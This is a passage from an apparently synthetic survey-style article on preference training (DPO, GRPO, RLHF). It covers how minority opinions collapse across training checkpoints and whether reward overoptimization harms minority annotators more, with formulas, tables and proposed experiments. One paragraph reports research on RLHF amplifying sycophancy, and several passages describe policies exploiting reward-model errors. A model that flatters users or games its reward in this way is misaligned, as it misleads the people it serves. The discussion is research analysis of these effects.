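The mathematics results show the same trade-off. On easy school problems, ordinary DPO solved 34% on the first attempt, while a version of Soft Preference Learning with slightly more entropy solved 24%. On the hardest problems, with 128 attempts at each, the Soft Preference Learning model solved 58% and ordinary DPO solved 49%. Less varied answers help when the usual method works and the user wants one answer.

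This defense is weaker for questions about politics, taste or how to live, where a dissenting label may be neither careless nor wrong. A single response can sometimes present both views, an option that the two-response calculation leaves out. Another option is to wait until after training and choose responses according to each user's priorities. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that, when people's priorities favor different responses, a policy trained on one set of priorities with a small enough $\beta$ serves people with other priorities less well than choosing after training would.

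A small $\beta$ can even help a distinguishable minority. In the earlier example, a group with 20% of all labels supplied 70% of those on prompts about religious fasting. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up giving that group's preferred answer on those prompts more than 99.9% of the time. A small $\beta$ favors whichever view has the most labels on similar prompts, so the same setting can almost eliminate the answers that a hidden minority prefers.

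## What happens to minority views from one policy checkpoint to the next?

The optimal-policy formula describes where training ends, but not how fast a policy gets there or what it loses on the way. Researchers can measure both by testing checkpoints saved during training. The published curves all track opinions, such as the least popular answer to a survey question, rather than individual annotators.

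### Margins during DPO

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) published the most direct curves of minority views across checkpoints in *No Preference Left Behind*. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into small talk and wrote a reply for every answer option. For each comparison, the researchers sampled the chosen reply's opinion according to a country's survey shares and picked the rejected opinion at random from the rest. They first trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then ran 20 passes of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

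Yao and colleagues labeled a comparison "majority" if its chosen reply expressed the most popular opinion on that question, and "minority" if it expressed the least popular. In both models, majority margins rose during DPO, while minority margins stayed negative and kept falling.

A perfect fit to this data would give much the same result. If two opinions have shares $s_i$ and $s_j$, the first beats the second $s_i/s_j$ times as often as it loses, so the best margin is $\ln(s_i/s_j)$. On a question about how well the European Union was responding to climate change, "somewhat good job" got 56% of the answers and "very bad job" got 8%, so a comparison that favors "very bad job" over "somewhat good job" has a best margin of ln(0.08/0.56) ≈ −1.95. No minority comparison can have a positive best margin, because the opinion it favors is the least popular one.

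The curves therefore match what the 80/20 example predicts for a hidden minority, but they don't show that DPO fitted the data badly. They also reveal little about people, because on the climate question "don't know" or a refusal to answer tied for the least common response at 6%.

### Distance from a country's opinions

A second measurement gives stronger evidence of harm. Yao and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match, to compare how often each model expressed each opinion with how often survey respondents did. On the climate question, a model that always said "somewhat good job" would have a distance of about 0.43 from the survey, using natural logarithms.

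| Model and country | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

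The distance fell during supervised fine-tuning, leveled off, and then rose quickly at the start of DPO. The optimal-policy formula predicts a rise, because even perfectly fitted margins would exaggerate the majority's lead at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Stating the opinion first

The last column of the table shows Yao and colleagues' own method, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO). The model first states an opinion $b$, using one of six special tokens and a short description, and then writes a reply $y$ that defends it:

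$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\,p(y \mid b, x).$$

The loss has two parts. The first pulls the model's probabilities for the opinions towards the survey shares. The second is the DPO loss on the replies, with the chosen reply's opinion added to the input.

Adding the opinion shows the model a disagreement that would otherwise be hidden, so it can fit both sides. Majority and minority margins both rose under GDPO, but they aren't directly comparable with DPO's margins because the GDPO model is given the opinion it has to defend. Used alone, the first part of the loss brought the model much closer to the survey shares, but the second did not.

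GDPO also came closest to the target shares on Amazon film reviews, where star ratings stood in for opinions. But it needs an opinion label for each response, which most preference datasets lack, and a separate model for each group. Training separately for each group doesn't guarantee equal results. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), DPO brought models closer to every group they targeted, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on every axis tested.

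### A collapse within 50 steps

Newer and larger models than GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B can also collapse. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer GlobalOpinionQA questions as a random adult from a given country. They trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

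The reward was designed to make the model reproduce the survey shares. Each answer's reward was twice its survey share, minus the fraction of the other samples that gave the same answer. Suppose a country splits 60/40 between A and B, and the algorithm samples two answers. If they are the same, both get the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves both at zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If they differ, A gets 1.2 and B gets 0.8, so the update favors A. The penalty for repetition therefore never affects the update, and the policy drifts towards always answering A.

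With two samples, the policy collapsed within 50 of its 200 training steps. Its squared error against the survey shares rose from 0.197 to 0.491, and on 97% of new questions at least 90% of its answers agreed with each other. Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group's reward, cut the error to 0.081. Ordinary GRPO with four or eight samples ended at about 0.18, hardly better than the untrained model. These runs used no learned reward model and no KL penalty, so the training algorithm alone can make a policy lose minority answers, even when the reward favors proportional ones.

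### The default answer and the other side

A policy that always gives the majority's answer by default might still give the minority's when someone asks for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether this ability survives training. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas written by GPT-4. Each offers two actions from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus group loyalty. For example, the choice may be between planning a trip in detail and leaving it open.

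The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which makes 12 runs per model and method. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. At each checkpoint they took three measurements on new questions:

- The default is the share of questions on which the model picks the trained side when the prompt favors neither.
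- Steerability is the share on which it follows instructions to take either side.
- Recognition is the share on which it can tell which action matches each side.

With supervised fine-tuning, all three models picked the trained side on nearly every new question early in the first pass through the data. Llama-3.1's default ended at 100%, while its recognition fell from 76% to 11%. The results were almost the same on questions about work and family, two topics left out of training.

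They also removed the answer options and had a language model rate Llama-3.1's written answers from 1 to 7. In the table, 4 means balanced. For default answers, 7 means full agreement with the trained side. When the prompt asked for the opposing side, 7 means full agreement with that side.

| Updates | Steerability, multiple choice | Default, written answers | Following the opposing side, written answers |
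|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

By update 48, about a tenth of the way through the first pass, the model's default had already shifted most of the way, but the model could still argue well for the opposing side. That ability later declined but never disappeared. At update 1,314, the model chose the trained option on almost every question even when told to choose the other, yet its written answers still leaned towards the requested side. GPT-4.1 mini's ability to argue the opposing side stayed high until the last two checkpoints. Training used only multiple-choice questions, so the near-total loss of steerability may be partly specific to that format.

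The two effects were easier to tell apart in the DPO runs. The default collapsed almost completely at every KL weight tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at a weight of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05. A policy can therefore have a one-sided default and still serve people who state a different preference.

### When some of the labels dissent

These runs used unanimous labels. For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models after flipping the labels on 25% or 45% of the questions. The table compares the median score gaps these models learned with the gaps that would match the labels, and shows how often the final policy picked the trained side by default. (The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the KL weight, so its values are converted here.)

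| Labels favoring the trained side | Learned gap | Gap matching the labels | Default at KL weight 0.2 | Default at KL weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 to 0.50 | no limit | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 0.03 to 0.26 | 1.10 | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.20 | 47% | 70% |

Each reward model trained for only six or seven steps, so the reward gaps between answers were far too small to match the labels. A gap of 0.23 gives the majority's answer a 56% chance when 75% of the labels favor it. Dissenters' log loss is therefore lower under such a model than under a calibrated one. Policy optimization erased this advantage, because dividing a gap of 0.23 by a KL weight of 0.001 shifts the policy's log-odds by 230 toward the majority's answer. Stopping a reward model early therefore protects a hidden minority only if policy optimization is also limited.

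The flipped labels were on randomly chosen questions, so there was no consistent minority for the model to learn. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because Dierking and colleagues ran each setting once and because, with unanimous labels, the final policies gave the two answer letters only 13% to 41% of their probability on average.

For written answers, the default moved further towards the trained side, from 4.42 to 6.16, as the KL weight fell from 0.2 to 0.001. Steerability declined with longer training, but a smaller KL weight did not make the decline worse. On a scale where 7 means fully following the instructions, steerability ended at 4.31 with a KL weight of 0.1 and at 5.38 with 0.001. In these runs, the claim that harder optimization makes a policy less steerable holds for multiple choice but not for written answers.

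### Restoring the ability to take the other side

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits, or because it can tell but gives its default answer anyway. On most questions where steering failed, the model also couldn't tell which answer fit. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained the final Llama-3.1 checkpoints only to identify which action matched a described view, using views from both sides.

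Steerability rose from about 1% to 95% and recognition rose to 94%, while the model still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of questions. Most of the recovery took only a few updates, which suggests the model had kept most of what it needed to represent the opposing view. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the gain may have come from practice with that kind of prompt.

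The researchers repeated the experiment with political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagreed. Training towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%, again with little change in the default. This test is closer to what real minorities face, although the model was never very good at representing either group on request.

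### Matching a chosen mix of views

Recognition training helps people who state their view, but not those who rely on the default. For them, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a third term to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q).$$

Here $p_\pi$ is how often the policy expresses each view, $q$ is the mix of views that the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy must follow it. If $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the mix that the first two terms alone would produce, the best mix is

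$$p(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

The new term changes only how often each view appears, not the relative probabilities of responses that express the same view. On the 60/40 pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy that starts at 50/50, a 60/40 target with $\lambda = 1$ would lower the majority's share of the answers from 98% to 68%. Even as $\beta$ approaches zero, that share would not rise above 69%.

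The researchers call this idea stance-distribution matching. To apply it, they use one language model to identify questions that involve a given dimension and to place each response on a seven-point scale. The training program keeps a running count of the stances in recent responses and adds $\lambda\ln\big(q(s)/\hat p(s)\big)$ to the reward, where $q(s)$ is the target share of stance $s$ and $\hat p(s)$ is its current share. At $\lambda = 1$, a stance with a target of 10% and a current share of 5% gets a bonus of 0.69.

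In two trial runs, a reward model pushed the policy towards one end of one dimension while the new term pushed the mix on another towards a target. The KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The rewarded side's share of the default still rose, to 97% and 91%, so the new term didn't block the reward's effect.

However, the running count combines answers to different questions. A policy could meet an even target by always giving one side's answer to half of the questions and the other side's answer to the rest. The policy might still never give the minority's answer to a given question.

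### Diversity at each stage

Many studies measure how varied a model's answers are instead of whose views they express. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the untuned model's diversity.

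| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on reasoning from only two other models and lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct version started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and was trained on data from more sources, which at first restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then reduced Instruct's diversity much more than Think's, which was already low. On prompts from PRISM, Think's diversity fell by 78% overall.

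None of this measures fit to minority annotators. Suppose 80% of annotators want answer A and 20% want B, and a policy starts by giving four answers equally often: A, B and two that nobody wants. If training removed the unwanted answers and the policy then gave A 80% of the time and B 20%, its diversity would fall, but it would match the annotators exactly. Another policy could look diverse by wording A in 20 different ways, without ever giving B.

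Karouzos and colleagues draw the same distinction. They found that Think's answers to PRISM prompts often contradicted one another despite their similar meaning scores, and they couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or inconsistency. On some tasks, much of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. The reinforcement learning stage used automatic checks instead of a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so its small effect doesn't show that RLHF would be harmless.

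### Early losses and partial recoveries

The largest shifts tend to come early, but the training data determine which stage causes them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on 550 questions based on PRISM prompts. Fine-tuning a small Llama-3 model on real chatbot conversations raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training.

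Later preference training on UltraFeedback and Anthropic HH changed the models' stances much less. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets mostly differ in style and take similar positions, so they contain little information about which position annotators prefer. A minority view could therefore disappear during supervised fine-tuning, before any annotator's comparison affects the model.

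To test preference training with a stronger signal, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of responses, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they labeled the supporting response as preferred, DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which fits its difficulty in reversing rankings. PPO left the stances almost unchanged, although a smaller KL weight allowed larger shifts. Yao and colleagues also paired opposing opinions, which may explain why their DPO curves moved so much.

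| Study | What declined | When | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Match to survey shares | Early in DPO | No recovery reported |
| Gao and colleagues | Match to survey shares | Within 50 of 200 steps | No recovery with the same algorithm |
| Dierking and colleagues | Balance of the default | Early in the first pass | Mostly stayed one-sided |
| Dierking and colleagues | Ability to argue the opposing side | Mostly after the default had shifted | Recognition training restored it |
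| Karouzos and colleagues | Diversity (Think) | Mostly in supervised fine-tuning | Broader data restored part of it |

Every recovery in the table required different training data. More steps on the original objective did not restore the default's balance or the match to survey shares. There is no reason to expect them to do so for a minority that the model can't distinguish, because the best margins on that minority's labels are negative.

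It is less clear whether a policy's default can recover after a collapse. GDPO, Team-GRPO and stance-distribution matching all started from models that had not yet been through the one-sided training, so their results show that developers can prevent much of the loss but leave open whether they can undo it. A direct test would be to continue training one of Yao and colleagues' final DPO checkpoints with GDPO and see whether its answers return to the survey shares.

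## Does reward overoptimization cost minority annotators more?

Preference collapse can remove minority answers even when the reward model is perfect. Overoptimization instead results from errors in the reward model, which can make a policy worse by everyone's standards. Researchers have measured it many times, but nearly always against a single standard of quality, so it is still unclear whether it harms minority annotators more than others.

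### The gold-reward experiment

Asking people to judge a policy at many points in training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies. They could then score the same responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

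They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold reward followed

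$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ have different values for the two methods. A larger $a$ means a faster early rise, and a larger $b$ means an earlier peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 samples.

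Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy reward, so KL divergence is a fair basis for comparing only runs that use the same method. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Newer curves

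DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. As KL divergence grew, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. Policies trained with small KL weights did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The RL formula above fitted these win rates well. For DPO, accuracy on preference pairs had almost no relation to the win rate, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the decline.

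Neither study gave a clean rule for how the best result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove for a simplified model that

$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Some datasets and proxies reach this limit to within a constant factor. Performance therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once $K$ passes about $\ln(pM)$, the data can't support further gains, and more optimization risks doing harm.

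They tested the data half of the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward at each dataset size followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit about as well. The law describes the peak gold reward but not how steeply the reward falls afterward.

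### Disagreement cost and proxy cost

All these curves use one gold reward. A minority's curve needs more careful interpretation, because a policy can fail a minority for two reasons. The pool's judgment may differ from the minority's, and the proxy may predict the pool's judgment inaccurately.

Let $G_m(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ gives the minority by the minority's own standard. Let $\pi_m$, $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ be policies optimized to the same KL divergence against the minority's true reward, the true pooled reward and the proxy. The minority's total loss is then

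$$G_m(\pi_m) - G_m(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) = \underbrace{G_m(\pi_m) - G_m(\pi_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{disagreement cost}} + \underbrace{G_m(\pi_{\text{pool}}) - G_m(\pi_{\text{proxy}})}_{\text{proxy cost}}.$$

Only the proxy cost can come from overoptimization. A perfect reward model of the whole pool would remove the proxy cost but leave the disagreement cost unchanged. The fair baseline is therefore $\pi_{\text{pool}}$. Comparing the minority's results with the majority's, or with the starting policy's, would mix the two costs.

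The baseline has to match the proxy-trained policy in KL divergence, because two rewards with different scales can move a policy by different amounts at the same KL weight. It should also use the same algorithm, because a better one would make the proxy look worse than it is. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling came close to this limit on two tasks, while PPO, DPO and GRPO fell well short.

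"True pooled reward" is most naturally defined here as the score that a reward model would learn from unlimited labels by the same pool. Average benefit to the annotators is a different target, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows how much the two can differ. In its example, the starting policy splits almost all the probability equally between responses $a$ and $b$ and gives $c$ a tiny amount. The KL limit of $\ln 2$ is just large enough for the policy to concentrate on $a$ or $b$. The score fitted to people's votes favors $b$, so RLHF concentrates on $b$, although $a$ would benefit people far more on average. If researchers used average benefit as the gold reward, they would attribute this loss to errors in the proxy, even though perfect data on votes could not prevent it.

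### A fall without any proxy error

A minority's gain can rise and then fall even when the reward model makes no mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, if a policy optimally trades a reward $r$ against a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, its gain on any second reward $r'$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right).$$

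The second quantity in the covariance is the factor by which optimization changes each response's probability. The theorem has been used to compare proxy and gold rewards, but $r'$ can also be a minority's reward. Under light optimization, the minority's gain is about $\mathrm{Cov}(r', r)/\beta$, so the minority benefits at first if its preferences agree overall with the pool's on the starting policy's responses.

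Suppose the starting policy gives a poor response A 90% of the time, a good response B 9% and a polarizing response C 1%. The true pooled rewards for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 3, and the minority's are 0, 1 and −1.

| KL weight | KL divergence | Share of A, B, C | Pooled gain | Minority gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 76%, 21%, 4% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 51%, 38%, 11% | 0.88 | 0.18 |
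| 0.5 | 2.17 | 9%, 50%, 41% | 2.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 4.26 | 0%, 6%, 94% | 2.73 | −0.97 |

Everyone prefers B to A, so the minority gains while the policy moves away from A. The minority loses once the policy starts replacing B with C. On a plot, this would look just like overoptimization, but the policy is optimizing the true pooled reward, so none of the minority's loss comes from using a proxy.

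### An earlier peak can hide an equal loss

Now suppose we use a real proxy, and both groups' gains follow the best-of-n curve $d(a-bd)$, with $b = 0.1$ for both, $a = 1$ for the majority, and $a = 0.5$ for the minority. These numbers are invented.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Majority gain | Minority gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
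| 25 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 36 | 6 | 2.40 | −0.60 |

The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, so the minority does best at a KL divergence of 6.25 and the majority at 25. A developer who stopped at the majority's peak would leave the minority no better off than before training. (With actual best-of-n sampling, a KL divergence of 6.25 takes about 1,400 samples per prompt and 25 would take about 200 billion, so the later rows only illustrate the shape.)

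Whether overoptimization hurt the minority more depends on what each group would have gained from optimizing the true pooled reward at the same KL divergence. The table below compares three possible baselines at a KL divergence of 25.

| Baseline | Majority's baseline gain | Minority's baseline gain | Majority's proxy cost | Minority's proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups keep gaining | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
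| The pool's taste stops helping the minority | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| The proxy mostly misjudges what the minority likes | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In the first row, each baseline gain is a straight line, $ad$, as theory predicts when rewards are normally distributed. Optimizing the proxy then reduces both groups' gains by $bd^2$, and the minority peaks sooner only because it had less to gain. In the second row, the minority's entire loss is a disagreement cost. Overoptimization harms the minority more only in the third row. The observed curves are identical in all three cases, so a plot of gold reward by group can't show which case holds without the baseline.

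### Reasons to expect more harm

A minority supplies fewer comparisons, and proxies trained on less data are less accurate. Gao and colleagues found that larger datasets gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Their reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but one pass over four times as much data helped a lot. A distinguishable minority with 5% of PRISM, or about 1,360 comparisons, would fall below that threshold if its taste had to be learned from its own labels. The threshold may be lower for current models, since Aouad and colleagues' smooth curve starts at 600 comparisons.

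Optimization can also turn a modest gap in reward accuracy between groups into a large gap in behavior. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, optimizing against a proxy gives the same policy as optimizing against the gold reward at the same KL weight $\beta$, except that each response's probability is multiplied by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Suppose the proxy overrates a bad response by 0.1 on the majority's prompts and by 0.2 on the minority's. At $\beta = 0.1$, these errors multiply the response's odds by 2.7 and 7.4. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factors rise to 7.4 and 55.

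The proxy's errors may also favor the majority's taste. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if a trait is more common among a policy's high-reward responses than among its other responses, stronger optimization makes it even more common. The effect is largest when some of the starting policy's responses show the trait and others don't, and it almost vanishes when nearly all or almost none do. The paper studies flattery, but its argument applies to any trait, including length.

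*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) reports this for a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but RLHF roughly doubled the length of the policy's summaries. Part of the harm to someone like Carla, who always wants the short response, would be a disagreement cost, because the pool does lean towards longer summaries. The rest would be a proxy cost, because little in the data supported doubling their length. The added length would harm Carla from the first unnecessary sentence, but would harm the others only once a summary became too long even for them.

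Collecting new labels during training, a common remedy for overoptimization, may not correct such errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining a reward model on the policy's own outputs can reinforce the errors the policy exploits. Minority annotators face a further problem because they can't choose answers that the policy has stopped producing.

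### Reasons to expect shared harm

Many of the reward model errors that policies exploit lead to changes that nobody wants. In the same experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of the responses in a dataset of assistant conversations were lists, and lists were as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. After RLHF, about 50% of the policy's responses were lists. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Belonging to the majority would give an annotator no reason to welcome either change.

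Having too few labels may also do less harm than the size of the shortage suggests. If a 5% group had its own reward model, trained on 5,000 of 100,000 comparisons, the square-root-of-logarithm law would predict a peak gain about 86% as high as with all 100,000, since $\sqrt{\ln 5{,}000/\ln 100{,}000} \approx 0.86$. This calculation ignores the law's constants and applies the law beyond the single gold reward with which Aouad and colleagues tested it. It also conflicts with the film review experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, in which separate reward models served small minorities poorly. Still, it shows that harm need not grow in proportion to the reduction in data.

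Proxy errors can even help a minority. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the proxy mistakenly scored B above C. Hard optimization would then settle on B. Compared with C, the pool loses 1 unit of reward and the minority gains 2, so the minority's proxy cost is negative. The more a group's tastes conflict with the pool's, the less it stands to lose from a reward model that represents the pool badly.

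The argument from shortcuts that reflect majority tastes seems the strongest of these, because it rests on changes that researchers have seen in real policies. But it implies extra harm only for minorities who dislike the trait the proxy overrates. For example, annotators who disagree with the majority about politics may share its view of padding.

### What researchers have measured

A limited search found no study that plots gold reward for individual annotators or groups against KL divergence or reinforcement learning steps. The nearest results include the win rates for simulated groups that Chakraborty and colleagues measured after PPO, but these come only from the end of training and have no baseline trained on the true pooled reward. The survey opinion curves in the previous section are also close, but they show how often a policy expresses a view, not how well its responses serve the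 people who hold it.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the best template for tracking a run. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one from a different developer graded the policy's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

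A judge that is too harsh or too generous by a constant amount can't produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve without changing its shape. Comparing only final checkpoints would have hidden much of the damage. But the stronger judge represents only one standard of quality, and the reward came from written criteria instead of annotators' comparisons.

### An experiment that would decide

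A researcher could extend Gao and colleagues' design by using two gold reward models, one for the majority and one for the minority. The two models would label a large set of response pairs in a fixed ratio, such as 90 majority labels to 10 minority labels. The researcher would train a small proxy reward model on a sample of these labels, and a much larger reward model on many more labels in the same ratio to approximate the true pooled reward. The researcher would then train two copies of the same starting policy with the same algorithm, one against the proxy and one against the larger model.

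At matching KL divergences, each group's gold model would score both policies. The proxy cost for group $g$ is

$$C_g(K) = G_g(\pi_{\text{pool}},K) - G_g(\pi_{\text{proxy}},K),$$

and overoptimization costs the minority more if $C_{\text{minority}}(K)$ exceeds $C_{\text{majority}}(K)$. Reward scales are arbitrary, so the researcher should first divide each gold reward by its standard deviation over the starting policy's responses. Several controls would help explain any difference:

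- Swapping the groups' shares would show whether the extra cost follows the smaller group or a particular taste, such as a preference for short answers.
- Changing the total number of labels while keeping the ratio fixed would separate the effect of having few labels from that of being outvoted.
- Running the experiment with and without a sign of group membership in the prompt would separate distinguishable minorities from hidden ones.
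- Training several proxies with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is chance.

A first version would need no policy training. With the covariance formula, a researcher can sample responses from the starting policy, score them with every reward model, and reweight them to find the ideal result at any KL weight. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, although small KL weights needed more. Later versions would still need actual PPO or DPO runs, because those algorithms end up far from the ideal.

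Choosing the gold judges is harder when real people replace simulated groups. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same preference data as the proxies revealed less overoptimization than a separate language model, so each group's judge should come from different data. The usual test of a judge, agreement with the whole annotator pool, could also select the wrong one. In simulations in *AltRA-Test* (2026), a judge that followed the larger group usually passed this test. One that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even when it was less noisy than the human annotators. Researchers should therefore validate each judge only against members of its own group. Jha's results showed that agreement on which model is best overall isn't enough.

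Some human judgments would also be needed. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people intend, for instance when annotators choose a response that only appears to do what they want, and a synthetic gold model can't capture this. Members of both groups could compare each trained policy's responses with the starting policy's. With 1,600 independent judgments per group and policy, or 6,400 at each KL divergence, the difference between the two groups' proxy costs, measured in win rates, would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. That would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points or more, but not a much smaller one.

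### Do reward ensembles protect minorities?

A common defense against overoptimization is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that the others won't overrate a response that one model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a setting like Gao and colleagues', with five proxy reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds. It compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. The last two methods practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. With PPO, they prevented it with a KL weight of only 0.01, while a single reward model needed 0.2.

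Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human-labeled data. Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately. On summaries, the best-of-n win rate over the starting policy was 90% for such an ensemble, 87% for one whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85% for a single model. But the ensembles did not prevent the doubling of summary length or the overuse of lists, because all their members made the same mistakes.

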